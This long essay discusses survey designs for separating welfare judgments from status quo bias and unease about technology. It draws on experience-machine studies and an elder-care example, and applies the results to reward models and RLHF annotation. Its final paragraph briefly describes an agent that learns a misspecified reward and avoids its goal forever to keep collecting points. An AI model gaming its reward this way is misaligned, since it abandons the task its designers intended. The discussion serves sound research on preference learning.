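Whether people refuse the pleasure also depends on how they would get it. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, 53% would accept a pill with pleasurable effects, and 89% would accept a pill that improved their general functioning. People who would take either pill can't be averse to every new technology that changes their lives.

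But the experience pill is both less strange than the machine and less of a break from reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes the pill still perceives the real world and only feels better about it. Her feelings may not fit her situation, but she doesn't spend her life with imaginary friends. The 24-point difference could therefore come from unfamiliarity, from the value people put on contact with reality, or from both.

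Losing real friends and family seems to matter a great deal. Basil Smith (2011) argued that De Brigard's students may have stayed in the machine to keep their relationships. He tested a similar scenario that put more emphasis on having to start life again in reality. In a more varied sample from two countries, 71% stayed.

Weijers tested two versions of the experience machine question on American online workers in 2018. He first offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences and none of the health problems of ordinary life. The machine would contain no other real people, only enhanced versions of the ones they liked. He asked what would be best for them, and 42% accepted. In the second version, given to another 101 people, all the participant's friends and family had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever the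 participant chose. Of this group, 68% accepted.

The share of people who stay out of the experience machine could halve even if how much each person valued reality changed only a little. The fall from 58% to 32% therefore doesn't justify the suggestion in Weijers's slides that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable.

The change has at least three possible explanations. Reality without friends is less pleasant, which matters to a hedonist too. Some people may have felt a duty to stay with their families, even though Weijers told them to ignore the effect on others. Others may think that time with the actual people they love is part of a good life. Both versions of the machine offered convincing copies of those people, so this last group was refusing the copies. For them, relationships are part of what makes reality valuable, and treating relationships as a bias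 would remove the judgement that Nozick was asking about.

Weijers also looked for traits that predicted the answers. In the first version, people had 37% lower odds of staying out for each extra point of interest in virtual reality on a seven-point scale. This would fit an unfamiliarity penalty, but people who like such technology may expect to enjoy it more. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, and interest in virtual reality predicted little in the version where friends and family had connected.

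### When respondents don't accept the scenario

People can answer a question about the machine while picturing something different from what the researcher described. Imaginative resistance is failing to accept a stipulation, as when someone reads that the machine works perfectly but still worries that it will break down. Overactive imagination is adding features that were not in the description.

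Weijers asked his students to explain their choices in Nozick's version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused showed imaginative resistance and 10% showed overactive imagination. If the two groups didn't overlap, dropping all of these answers would leave about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 74% would still choose reality. This calculation favours the machine because it removes mistakes only from the refusals.

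Another 9% of the refusers objected that coming out of the machine every two years, as the 1974 version requires, would be depressing. A hedonist could reasonably make this objection, since it has nothing to do with the value of reality.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people answer the question much better. Löhr (2018) found imaginative failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across several versions of the thought experiment. Some of their reasons were about husbands, sons and girlfriends, although Nozick had tried to set duties to others aside.

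It isn't always clear which answers count as failures. Weijers classed the objection that the machine seems scary or unnatural as overactive imagination, but one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing the machine is that it is artificial. A man who says he can't ignore his son may have missed an instruction or may be saying what makes his life worth living. Weijers also acknowledges that the reasons people give may not be what moved them, because they often can't observe the causes of their own intuitions.

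In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers offers an explanation for these failures. Drawing on research in psychology, he argues that people judge a new situation partly by unconsciously matching it to their most similar past experiences. When a scenario is very short, they fill in the missing details from those memories, so simplifying a scenario can bring in more irrelevant material. When a scenario describes something they have never encountered, their memories may contradict it. For example, someone who reads that a machine never fails will still have owned machines that did. The same thing could happen to a respondent who reads that the equipment in Week B is reliable.

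Smith goes further and argues that surveys can't test the experience machine at all, because respondents can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that people may reason better without the fear that a real offer would cause. This is a fair reply for questions about principle, but it helps less with predictions of what a life would be like, because calm reflection doesn't supply the knowledge those predictions depend on.

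### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland accepts that De Brigard and Weijers reduced some distortions, but argues that their results don't support hedonism. In Weijers's scenario, the machine makes Boris's life vastly more enjoyable. Someone can think that reality is good in itself and still pick the machine for him, because that much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland thinks many people hold this view. De Brigard's results fit it, since far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when they were really rich and living in Monaco.

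To test whether reality counts for anything, Rowland again used a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in the machine and half in the real world, but made his two possible futures equally long and equally happy. Boris's best experiences had come equally from both. He would not remember choosing, and the machine would never malfunction. Of 81 online workers, 73 (90%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 95%) said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who picked the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

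The form had only two boxes, so respondents couldn't say that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. The encyclopedia calls this a serious mistake that undermines the study. As in the care example, a forced choice can record indifference as a preference.

Rowland replies by citing the explanations that respondents wrote. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose, and most described reality as mattering in itself. If indifferent people had chosen at random, about as many would have picked the machine as reality, but hardly anyone picked the machine without some other reason.

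The assumption about random ticking is the weak part of the argument. A respondent who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still tick "real life" every time, because she leaves a 5% chance that reality adds something, and Boris gives up no pleasure to have it. Critics call this the freebie problem. The written explanations make it unlikely that most of the 73 reasoned this way, though some people may have thought of a reason only after ticking the box.

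The result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it shows very little about how much. Weijers's version gives a better indication, since 45% of his students still chose reality for Boris even though it meant giving up a vastly more enjoyable life.

Moral judgments may also affect how people compare lives that feel the same. Roger Crisp (2006) described a person who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and another who has identical experiences in a machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) object that the real novelist does some good for the world, so people may admire her life more without thinking it better for her. Rowland told respondents to ignore the effects on anyone but Boris. That reduces the problem if they complied, but the studies of imaginative resistance suggest that some would not.

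When the question is about a whole society instead of one life, it is harder to keep moral views from influencing the answers. Inglis (2021) asked students in China about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future that people should want to achieve. The rest may have been judging welfare, but they may also have thought that a society that does nothing but feel pleasure is a moral failure, or found the idea repellent.

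### Paying for what someone will never know

Economists have tested a similar idea without a machine. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) have participants choose for another participant, Alex, who will receive two economics books. The books contain either real handwritten notes to him from the authors or indistinguishable fakes. The participants know that Alex prefers the real notes.

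Alex also gets a surprise bonus. According to the design in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), participants answer twelve questions that show how much of the bonus they would take away to get him the real notes. In one, they choose whether he gets the books with real notes or the books with fake notes and $5. They answer once assuming he will learn which books he has, and again assuming he won't.

Suppose a participant would give up $5 of the bonus when Alex will know. If she would also give up $5 when he will never know, she treats the real notes as good for him whatever he believes. If she would give up nothing in that second case, only his beliefs matter to her. An amount in between, such as $2, suggests that both the real notes and his beliefs matter to her.

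In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports results from this approach, in which participants choose for others. 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of that person's beliefs, 22% as dependent only on beliefs, and 29% as dependent on both beliefs and facts. So about 71% gave some weight to facts that the other person would never discover.

The experiment avoids several problems with the experience machine question. Both options are books, so neither is strange, and nobody has to imagine leaving their family. The choices also have real consequences, though for Alex rather than the person choosing. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole preference for reality to fear of technology or attachment to the status quo.

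But the participants knew what Alex wanted, so they may have been respecting his wishes rather than judging that real notes are better for anyone. Many philosophers hold that getting what you want is good for you even if you never find out, and on their view the results are direct evidence about welfare. A hedonist could answer that participants were only deferring to Alex's wishes, which was easy to do because they had nothing at stake themselves.

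### What a reward model would learn

Reward models fitted separately to the answers from each version would give very different scores:

| Version of the question | Chose the machine | Score gap in favour of reality |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard: already connected, reality is a prison | 87% | −1.95 |
| Weijers: friends and family have already connected | 68% | −0.75 |
| Weijers: Boris would enjoy the machine far more | 55% | −0.18 |
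| De Brigard: already connected, reality is Monaco | 50% | 0 |
| De Brigard: already connected, told nothing else | 46% | 0.17 |
| Weijers: a personal machine, friends still outside | 42% | 0.32 |
| Hindriks and Douven: an experience machine | 29% | 0.90 |
| Weijers: Nozick's 1974 version | 16% | 1.62 |
| Rowland: Boris would be equally happy in both | 10% | 2.21 |

Some of the variation in acceptance rates is unrelated to the ideas being tested. Weijers describes his 2018 machine as essentially a clean version of Nozick's original, yet 42% of the online workers accepted it, while only 16% of the students had accepted the original. The samples, the wording and the year all differed. Comparisons within one researcher's work are safer, and they suggest that the status quo, the method of delivery and the loss of relationships each matter, although no experiment isolates a single cause perfectly.

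People therefore refuse the machine for several reasons, and researchers can't treat every refusal as a verdict on welfare or as bias. Some people distrust the technology or misread the scenario, and others want to keep the life and the people they already have. Many also value reality. Rowland's version removes the advantage of the status quo and still produces the largest majority for reality of any version, which would be very odd if the status quo effect were the only reason for refusing.

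It would still be a mistake to apply the gap of 2.21 to elder care. In Week B, the woman lives in the real world and knows that her companion is a machine, so she loses far less contact with reality than Boris would. She does lose the company of the care worker, the neighbour and the volunteer. Weijers's comparison between scenarios with and without friends left outside the machine is probably the best guide to how people judge that loss. Answers to the two scenarios differed by 26 points, for reasons that a hedonist and Nozick would interpret differently.

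## Which designs separate welfare judgements from aversion, and what does each assume?

Experience machine surveys often changed several things in a question at once, which makes it hard to tell what each change removed. In the earlier formula, the log-odds of choosing Week B are Δw − n − s, where Δw is the judged welfare advantage, n is the unfamiliarity penalty and s is the status quo effect. A useful design makes n or s cancel out, or changes one of them by itself so that researchers can measure it.

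### Swapping which week she has now

In the simplest design, a random half of the respondents read that the woman has Week A now, and the rest read that she has Week B. The status quo effect then works in opposite directions:

Week A is current: log-odds of choosing B = Δw − n − s

Week B is current: log-odds of choosing B = Δw − n + s

Suppose 20% choose Week B in the first version and 60% in the second. The log-odds are −1.39 and 0.41. Half their difference is s, which is 0.90. Their average is −0.49, in which s cancels out, and it corresponds to 38% choosing Week B. With 200 people answering each version, s and the average each have a 95% margin of error of about 0.22.

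The average still contains n, because Week B is unfamiliar to respondents in both versions. If n is zero, Δw is −0.49 and respondents think Week B is worse for the woman. If n is 0.90, Δw is 0.41 and they think it is better for her.

The calculation also assumes that the status quo effect is equally strong in both directions and that nothing else changes. Switching costs can break this assumption. Suppose respondents think that learning to use the equipment would make the woman worse off by 0.6, and that going back to human carers would make her worse off by 0.2. Half the difference then includes 0.4 from switching costs as well as s, and the average falls by 0.2. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling respondents that either change would be free and easy, provided respondents believe this.

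Another problem with real choices is that people usually know their current option best. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% chose the service they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. In the less reliable group, 58.3% stayed with their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Familiarity could explain some of this apparently strong status quo effect, because customers in each group had lived with their own service and may have organised their households around it.

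### The reversal test

People sometimes call the swap a reversal test, but the EA Forum reference page *Reversal test* distinguishes it from the test Bostrom and Ord gave that name. In the swap, someone considering a move to another city imagines that she already lives there and asks whether she would move back. Bostrom and Ord instead take a quantity that could go up or down and ask about a change in each direction.

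Suppose the woman has ten hours of human company a week, and a respondent thinks that eight would be worse for her. The test is to ask about twelve. If twelve would be better, the respondent thinks more company is good for her. If twelve would also be worse, the respondent has to explain why ten is the best number. Bostrom and Ord argue that few values of such a quantity are better than those on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them. A respondent who can't explain why ten is best gives them reason to suspect status quo bias.

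There are often good explanations. The woman might get tired after ten hours. For bodily traits such as heart size, evolution may have found the best value. Transition costs can also justify leaving things alone. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which may be better for the United States but expensive to adopt. Risk is also a good reason if the expected harm from surprises is greater than the expected benefit, though Bostrom and Ord warn that people may find the possible harms easier to picture than the possible benefits.

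The test works less well for comparing Week A with Week B. If the quantity is hours of AI care, Week A already has zero, so respondents can't be asked about a decrease. The two weeks also differ greatly, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, says that failing the test is only fallible evidence of an irrational bias.

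In a survey, the test would be stronger if combined with the swap. Researchers could tell some respondents that the woman has ten hours of company and others that she has fourteen. If each group thinks its own number is best, it becomes very hard to defend the coincidence that her current number is also the best one, since the same woman can't be best off at both. Even then, researchers would learn nothing about n, because both groups are judging ordinary human company.

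### The double reversal test

To address transition costs and risk, Bostrom and Ord use a longer scenario about intelligence. A chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe, permanent therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so unless someone intervenes, people will become more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people who had never been poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for giving it to them too.

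In a care version, the woman's neighbour might break a hip and be unable to visit for six months, so the family installs an AI companion that makes up for the lost company. The neighbour then recovers, and respondents judge whether the family should take the companion away. If they say no, they seem to accept that the woman is better off with both the companion and the neighbour's visits, which is a reason to have installed the companion even if the neighbour had never been injured.

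This tests adding a machine to the woman's life, whereas Week B takes people out of it. The answer can also reflect status quo bias. She already has the companion by the end of the story, so someone with a strong bias would keep it whatever they thought of its benefits. The woman has also already learned to use it, so the answer doesn't show that learning was worth the trouble.

Bostrom and Ord consider a related objection, that people in their story would have got used to the therapy. They reply that this could hardly justify opposing cognitive enhancement. That may be right for intelligence, but in elder care it matters a great deal whether people get used to a machine. In the elder-care story, the woman is used to the companion but the respondent is not, and her familiarity with it may or may not make it seem less strange to the respondent.

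### Making both options new

Researchers can also remove the status quo effect by writing a scenario that has no status quo. Rowland did this by telling respondents that Boris had to choose one of two new forms of life, and that he would not go on living if he chose neither. In the care example, researchers would only need to say that the woman is moving to a new town and has no arrangements there yet. Respondents' log-odds of choosing Week B would then be Δw − n, which is the same quantity that the swap gives by averaging. This design would need only one version of the question.

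The unfamiliarity penalty cancels only if both options are equally strange. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, proposes such a choice. You must enter an experience machine and choose between two equally pleasant programmes, one that copies the people you like and one that copies the places you like. Any fear of the machine counts equally against both, so the choice should reflect how much you value familiar people and places. Weijers presents this as a thought experiment and gives no survey results.

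Comparing two AI-run weeks would cancel the penalty in the same way but leave out human care. Researchers would learn more by including an unfamiliar human arrangement. Suppose Week C puts the woman in a shared house where students live rent-free in return for looking after older residents. Few respondents will have lived like that. If they reject Week C about as often as Week B when the ratings are the same, strangeness may account for much of the opposition to AI care. If they accept Week C easily, they probably object to the AI itself. But even if the two arrangements are equally rare, the student house may feel less strange because respondents can imagine it more easily.

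### Choosing for a stranger and holding happiness equal

A respondent who chooses for herself may think of her own friends, her home and how she would feel about the decision. These need not affect her answer when she chooses for a stranger. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers also presents a version of the question about a friend, which tells respondents that they would never give the friend their opinion. This should reduce any feeling of responsibility for the outcome.

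The stranger still has a current life, so this design leaves s in place unless the researchers also make both options new. It may leave n too, because people can feel uneasy on someone else's behalf. It can also remove too much, because respondents who have met neither the stranger nor the stranger's neighbour of ten years can easily give that neighbour up, even though the loss would hurt the stranger.

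The care question is already about someone the respondent doesn't know, but many respondents will picture their own mother. Researchers could ask them afterwards whom they had in mind.

Making the two lives equally happy tests only whether anything except happiness affects the choice. If Week A and Week B have the same ratings and 70% still choose Week A, something else must be responsible. It could be a belief that real company is good in itself, n, s, or doubt about the ratings.

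Researchers can measure this remainder by making the ratings unequal again, in known steps. Suppose 30% choose Week B when the ratings are equal, and 50% choose it when its ratings are two points higher. The two-point advantage then offsets everything else that counts against Week B. This expresses the remainder in rating points, which people can understand, but it doesn't separate the remainder's causes.

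### Leaving out the machine

Researchers could describe the weeks only by their results, such as how often someone misses a dose of medicine, how long the woman waits for help and how lonely she feels. A respondent who never learns that Week B involves an AI system can't reject it for that reason, so the respondent's choice reflects a judgement of those results.

This method can miss what people care about. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its original drink with New Coke, which had done much better in blind taste tests. The tests correctly measured which drink tasted better, but according to Nebel, customers rejected the change because they objected to losing the old drink, not because they disliked the taste. Nebel attributes the failure to status quo bias, but he notes that some people may have seen the original Coke as part of their culture.

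Describing the woman's week by its results would likewise leave out whether there is a person in the room, so respondents who think this matters couldn't express that view.

Collecting answers both with and without the machine in the description is safer. Suppose 70% choose Week B when the description leaves out the machine, and 30% of a different random group choose it when the machine is mentioned. Mentioning the machine then lowers the log-odds of choosing Week B from 0.85 to −0.85, a drop of about 1.7. This drop includes unease about machines, doubts about whether they work and the wish for real company. Researchers can use it to measure how much they have to explain, whereas a reward model trained only on the first group's answers would leave out the whole effect.

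### Giving people experience first

None of these designs reliably changes n by itself. To estimate n, researchers need to vary how familiar respondents are with AI care while keeping the two weeks the same.

Comparing people who already use AI care with people who don't can confuse the effect of using it with differences in who chooses to use it. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 older people, 400 like gadgets and 80% of them prefer Week B. The other 600 don't like gadgets, and 20% of them prefer Week B. An AI care service opens, and 300 of the first group and 60 of the second sign up. Even if using the service changes nobody's mind, 70% of users will prefer Week B, compared with 29% of non-users. The gap in log-odds is 1.72, and all of it comes from who chose to sign up. People who try the service and leave because they hate it bias the comparison further, because they are then counted as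 non-users.

Assigning experience at random avoids this. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers assigned about 980 people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI system for 28 days. At the start and the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI system or a human.

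| Conversations | Preferred AI at the start | Preferred AI at the end | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +0.50 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +0.46 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −0.08 |

The non-personal group also used an AI system for a month, but became no keener to confide in one. Using AI in general therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and people may need experience of the particular use they are judging. The groups differed more at the start than random assignment would usually produce, so the result needs some caution. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of preferring AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% interval 2.09 to 4.38).

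The month may have reduced n or given people a better-informed Δw. They may also have become attached to the AI system, which would have changed their preferences without improving their lives. According to the paper's title, AI emotional support is better only when people choose it. If so, people assigned to AI care in a trial may benefit less than people who ask for it.

There is a separate reason to let respondents practise before their answers are recorded. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) ran simulations in which one program tried to infer another's preferences from its moves around a small grid. There were 25 possibilities, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the moving program was still learning its way around but the observing program assumed it had already learned, the observer's final probability for the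 right answer was barely above 4%. The observer did worst on the earliest moves, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task first.

Giles and Chan also found that learning can reveal preferences. If a machine has two buttons that each give an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choice reveals nothing. Someone who doesn't yet know this, and who presses the same button again after getting an apple but switches after a banana, shows that she prefers apples. Similarly, researchers may learn more from how a respondent's answers change after a trial of AI care than from her final answer alone. However, Giles and Chan studied simulated agents whose preferences stayed fixed while they learned, and people's preferences may change.

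### One study of the care example

A factorial study, which tests every combination of several changes, can measure more of the terms at once, though no single design isolates them all. For the care example, researchers could use three factors.

- **Preparation.** All respondents spend two weeks using an AI system for recipes and travel plans, so they have similar recent experience of AI in general. One group does nothing else. A second also reads accurate results from homes with AI care, including how often the equipment fails. A third reads the same results and also lives with an AI companion and medicine reminders for those two weeks.
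- **Current arrangement.** The woman has either Week A or Week B now.
- **Ratings.** Week A always gets 7 for care and 6 for company. Week B gets either the same ratings or the original 9 and 8.

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or cells. With 300 people in each, the study needs 3,600 people, and each of them answers one question:

> An 82-year-old woman lives alone and needs help with washing, meals and medicines. For the past year she has had Week [A/B]. She could keep it or change to the other one. Changing would cost her nothing, she would need no time to get used to it, and she could change back whenever she liked. Nobody would lose a job. Thinking only of how good an ordinary week is for her, which week is better for her?

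The possible answers are "Week A", "Week B", "No difference" and "I can't tell". Respondents then predict how the woman herself would rate her care and company in each week. Finally, they say whether one week would still be better for her if she felt exactly the same in both.

Before the study begins, researchers should also measure what respondents already know about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a survey of military cadets and the general public, measures three things separately: factual knowledge (with two quiz questions), having heard about AI, and having used it. It also combines them into one index. It would be better to keep them separate in the care study, since someone can read about AI care every day without having tried it.

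The regression for the main question is

log-odds of choosing B = a + b₁I + b₂T + sC + gR

I is 1 for everyone who read the results and 0 for the rest. T is 1 for those who also tried the companion. C is 1 if Week B is current and −1 if Week A is, and R is 1 if Week B has the higher ratings. The Rao-Kupper model can handle the "no difference" answers. Researchers should report separately how many people in each group can't tell, because the trial may well reduce that number.

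Here are some invented estimates:

| Term | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| a | −1.0 | Support for B without preparation, with equal ratings and the status quo effect averaged out |
| b₁ | 0.2 | Effect of reading the results |
| b₂ | 0.5 | Further effect of trying the companion |
| s | 0.4 | Status quo effect |
| g | 0.6 | Effect of higher ratings for B |

With these numbers, 20% of people choose Week B if they have had no preparation, the ratings are equal and Week A is current. The share rises to 67% if they have tried the companion, Week B has the higher ratings and Week B is current. Trying the companion is worth 0.5 and two rating points are worth 0.6, so trying the companion has the same effect as about 1.7 rating points.

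With 3,600 people, the margin of error would be about 0.07 for s and 0.17 for b₂. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true b₂ of 0.24. Some people will stop using the companion after a day or two. Researchers should still count them in their assigned group, because dropping them would bring back the self-selection that random assignment was meant to prevent.

Different results would support different explanations:

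| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Each week gets more support when it is current | Status quo effect |
| Reading the results raises support for B and the ratings that people predict for the woman | Doubts that evidence can correct |
| Trying the companion raises support, but the predicted ratings stay the same | Unfamiliarity penalty |
| Trying the companion moves support and predicted ratings in the same direction | Learning about her welfare |
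| People who tried the companion predict equal ratings but still choose A, and say it would be better even if she felt the same | A considered value, such as real company |

The evidence for an unfamiliarity penalty would be the most open to challenge. Unease can also lower the predicted ratings, so a fall in unease could be mistaken for learning. Two weeks with a companion are also very different from depending on machines for years, especially for a healthy adult of 40. The trial can only measure the part of the penalty, n, that goes away in two weeks.

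Estimating Δw from the regression therefore still requires an assumption. After the trial, the invented estimates sum to −1.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.3 when the ratings are equal. If two weeks removed all of the unease, Δw is −0.3, and people think human care is slightly better for the woman's welfare. If 0.5 of unease remained, Δw is 0.2, and they think the machines are slightly better for it. A longer trial could help decide between these by showing whether support for Week B keeps rising.

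### What a clean design can throw away

The main objection to all these designs is that something they remove as a bias may be a real value. Nebel argues that this may be true of the preference for the status quo. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if they could replace them with something equally good or better. His example is the biblical Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. The new children don't make up for the old ones, because Job loved particular people.

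The same could be true of the woman's neighbour. If she has known him for ten years, a new companion with a higher rating may not replace him. In the swap, the value of that friendship supports Week A when Week A is her current life, but not when she has spent the past year with Week B and hardly knows him. Half of that value is therefore counted in s, and averaging the two versions removes it. The other half stays in the average and counts against Week B, even for a woman who has no such friend.

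Not everything that exists now deserves this protection. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no costs or accidents, and many people would see no reason to keep to the left for its own sake. Bostrom and Ord discuss an experiment in which students received a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, and about 90% refused to exchange it for the other. They accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational. But someone judging what is good for other people has to do more than report her own attachments. By that standard, a welfare judgement should include the woman's attachment to her neighbour, but perhaps not the respondent's attachment to human care in general.

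Further questions can separate some of these cases. Weijers describes an experiment by Basil Smith in which people who left a simulated life would find their friends and surroundings recreated exactly in reality. The care study could similarly add a version in which the neighbour keeps visiting in both weeks. If s fell sharply in that version, much of the original s probably reflected concern for the friendship.

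Practice can also remove a well-founded worry. A respondent may worry that an old woman with a tireless companion will gradually stop seeing other people. Two pleasant weeks with the companion might end that worry, even though two weeks is too short to show whether it was justified. The regression would then count the loss of the worry as a fall in aversion.

The best reply to the objection is to report the components separately and not delete any by default. With the invented estimates, developers would publish 0.4 for the status quo effect, 0.2 for correctable doubts, 0.5 for what changed with practice and −0.3 for what remained. They would then have to say which components their reward model includes, and why. If a woman has an old friend next door, it might be right to count the friendship in full by adding back the half that went into s. The friendship shouldn't count at all for a woman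 who has just moved to a town where she knows nobody, so developers should also remove the half left in the −0.3.

The developers still have to decide whether to count the 0.5, because a reward model must give each week one score. But if they drop it, families and other critics can see that and argue about whether the 0.5 was unease or a warning.

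## What should respondents be asked, and does reflection help?

Whether developers should count the 0.5 depends partly on why they asked people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play and argues that developers rarely say which one they mean.

### What an answer is for

In the first role, extension, annotators apply the developers' standard to cases the developers have no time to judge. Developers can overrule answers they disagree with. OpenAI used annotators this way for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them.

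In the second role, an answer is evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community believes, such as whether most people find a word offensive. Developers who ignore good evidence make a mistake, even if they set up the survey themselves.

The third role is authority, where an answer counts because of who gives it. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority over how an AI system behaves. But he thinks a randomly chosen group that represents the public can have some, provided the developers agree to be bound by it. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

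Here is how the roles might apply to the two weeks, with questions adapted from Coyne's sample wordings:

| Role | Question | Who should answer | What a 70–30 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which week better fits our guidelines on good care? | People who judge as the developers would | The 30 probably misread the guidelines |
| Evidence about a fact | From what you know, in which week would she be less lonely? | People who know both kinds of care | The 70 are probably right, if their errors are independent |
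| Evidence about opinion | Which week would most people here think is better for her? | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Opinion is divided, and the split is itself the finding |
| Authority | As a representative of this town, which week should its care service offer? | A random, representative panel | Week A wins, if the panel decides by majority |

The last column affects the reward model. If developers keep the split, the gap is 0.85, as in the original care example. If they take a majority vote first and train only on the winner, the label is 1 and no finite gap minimises the loss. Coyne thinks a single winning answer is usually fine for extension and for evidence about facts, but wrong for evidence about opinion, because it erases the disagreement that developers wanted to measure.

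The case for trusting a majority about facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 respondents independently has a 60% chance of being right about the woman's loneliness, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if unfamiliarity misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Agreement between annotators doesn't protect against this, since people who share an unease will agree with one another.

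"Which week is better for her?" doesn't fit neatly into one row because it combines questions of fact, such as how lonely she would be, with the question of whether a machine's company is worth less even if she enjoys it just as much. Reasonable people may never agree about the second. Coyne thinks the evidence role is unsuitable when no independent standard settles a question, which leaves extension or authority. But a panel that may decide what the town pays for has no obvious right to decide what makes this woman's life go well, and she has a better claim than anyone on it, at least about her own priorities.

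Coyne recommends splitting such questions into parts and collecting answers to each part in a different way. For elder care, people who have lived with AI care could report what it is like, the woman could say how much company and control matter to her, and a panel could decide what the public service offers. Coyne accepts that somebody still has to combine the parts into one score, but replies that an ordinary reward model already weighs them against one another implicitly.

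Problems arise when developers mix conflicting roles. If they recruit a representative panel and then remove members who disagree with their staff, the panel is no longer representative. Developers may also tell the public that the panel made the decisions when they kept control themselves, which would make them look less responsible for any harm than they are.

Vague instructions mix the roles too. Asked "Which is better?", one annotator may follow what she takes to be company policy, while another gives her own opinion. Coyne suspects this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. He argues persuasively about what developers should specify, but he reports no experiments on whether annotators would then answer differently, and he calls for research on that.

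### Judging a week by what happens in it, or by where it leads

Even someone who knows what her answer is for can judge a stretch of behaviour in different ways. Most reward learning assumes that she adds up how good each moment is. For two clips, the probability that she prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

where R is the total reward within a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a model based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formulas are

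regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given point. Regret is zero for perfect behaviour and increases with every mistake.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car is about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Here are some invented numbers:

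| | V(start) | R | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher total reward, so the model based on total reward predicts that 73% of people will choose it. The regret model predicts that only 2% will, because the first driver gave up a safe position and the second did as well as possible.

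The same problem could arise with the two weeks. Adding the original ratings for care and company gives Week A 13 points and Week B 17. Suppose a respondent accepts those ratings but thinks that the woman will drift apart from her neighbour if she spends the week with machines, and that this will lose her 6 points later. Both weeks start from the same place, so Week A comes out ahead by 2. A reward model fitted on the assumption that the respondent judged only the week itself has to take 6 points off Week B to match the same answer. The respondent's worry about the future then looks like a dislike of AI care, and developers could easily mistake it for an unfamiliarity penalty.

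Luck also separates the two models. When results are uncertain, regret compares the average result of each decision with the average result of the best one:

regret = sum over steps of [V(state) − Q(state, action)]

Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and then behaving as well as possible. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 100 chance of paying $100. The buyer loses $1 on average, so buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether or not she wins. A clip in which she wins has a total reward of 98, which is higher than that of a clip in which someone sensibly keeps her money, but the regret model predicts that only 27% of people will prefer the winning clip. Conversely, a family that picks well-tested equipment and is unlucky when it fails would do badly on total reward but well on regret.

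Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a simple driving game better than total reward did, and that reward functions learned with it led to better driving. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify the best behaviour, while unlimited answers based on total reward sometimes aren't. For example, in a game where a player loses 1 point per step until she reaches a goal, a learned reward of +1 per step would predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change the difference between their totals. But an agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal forever to keep collecting points.

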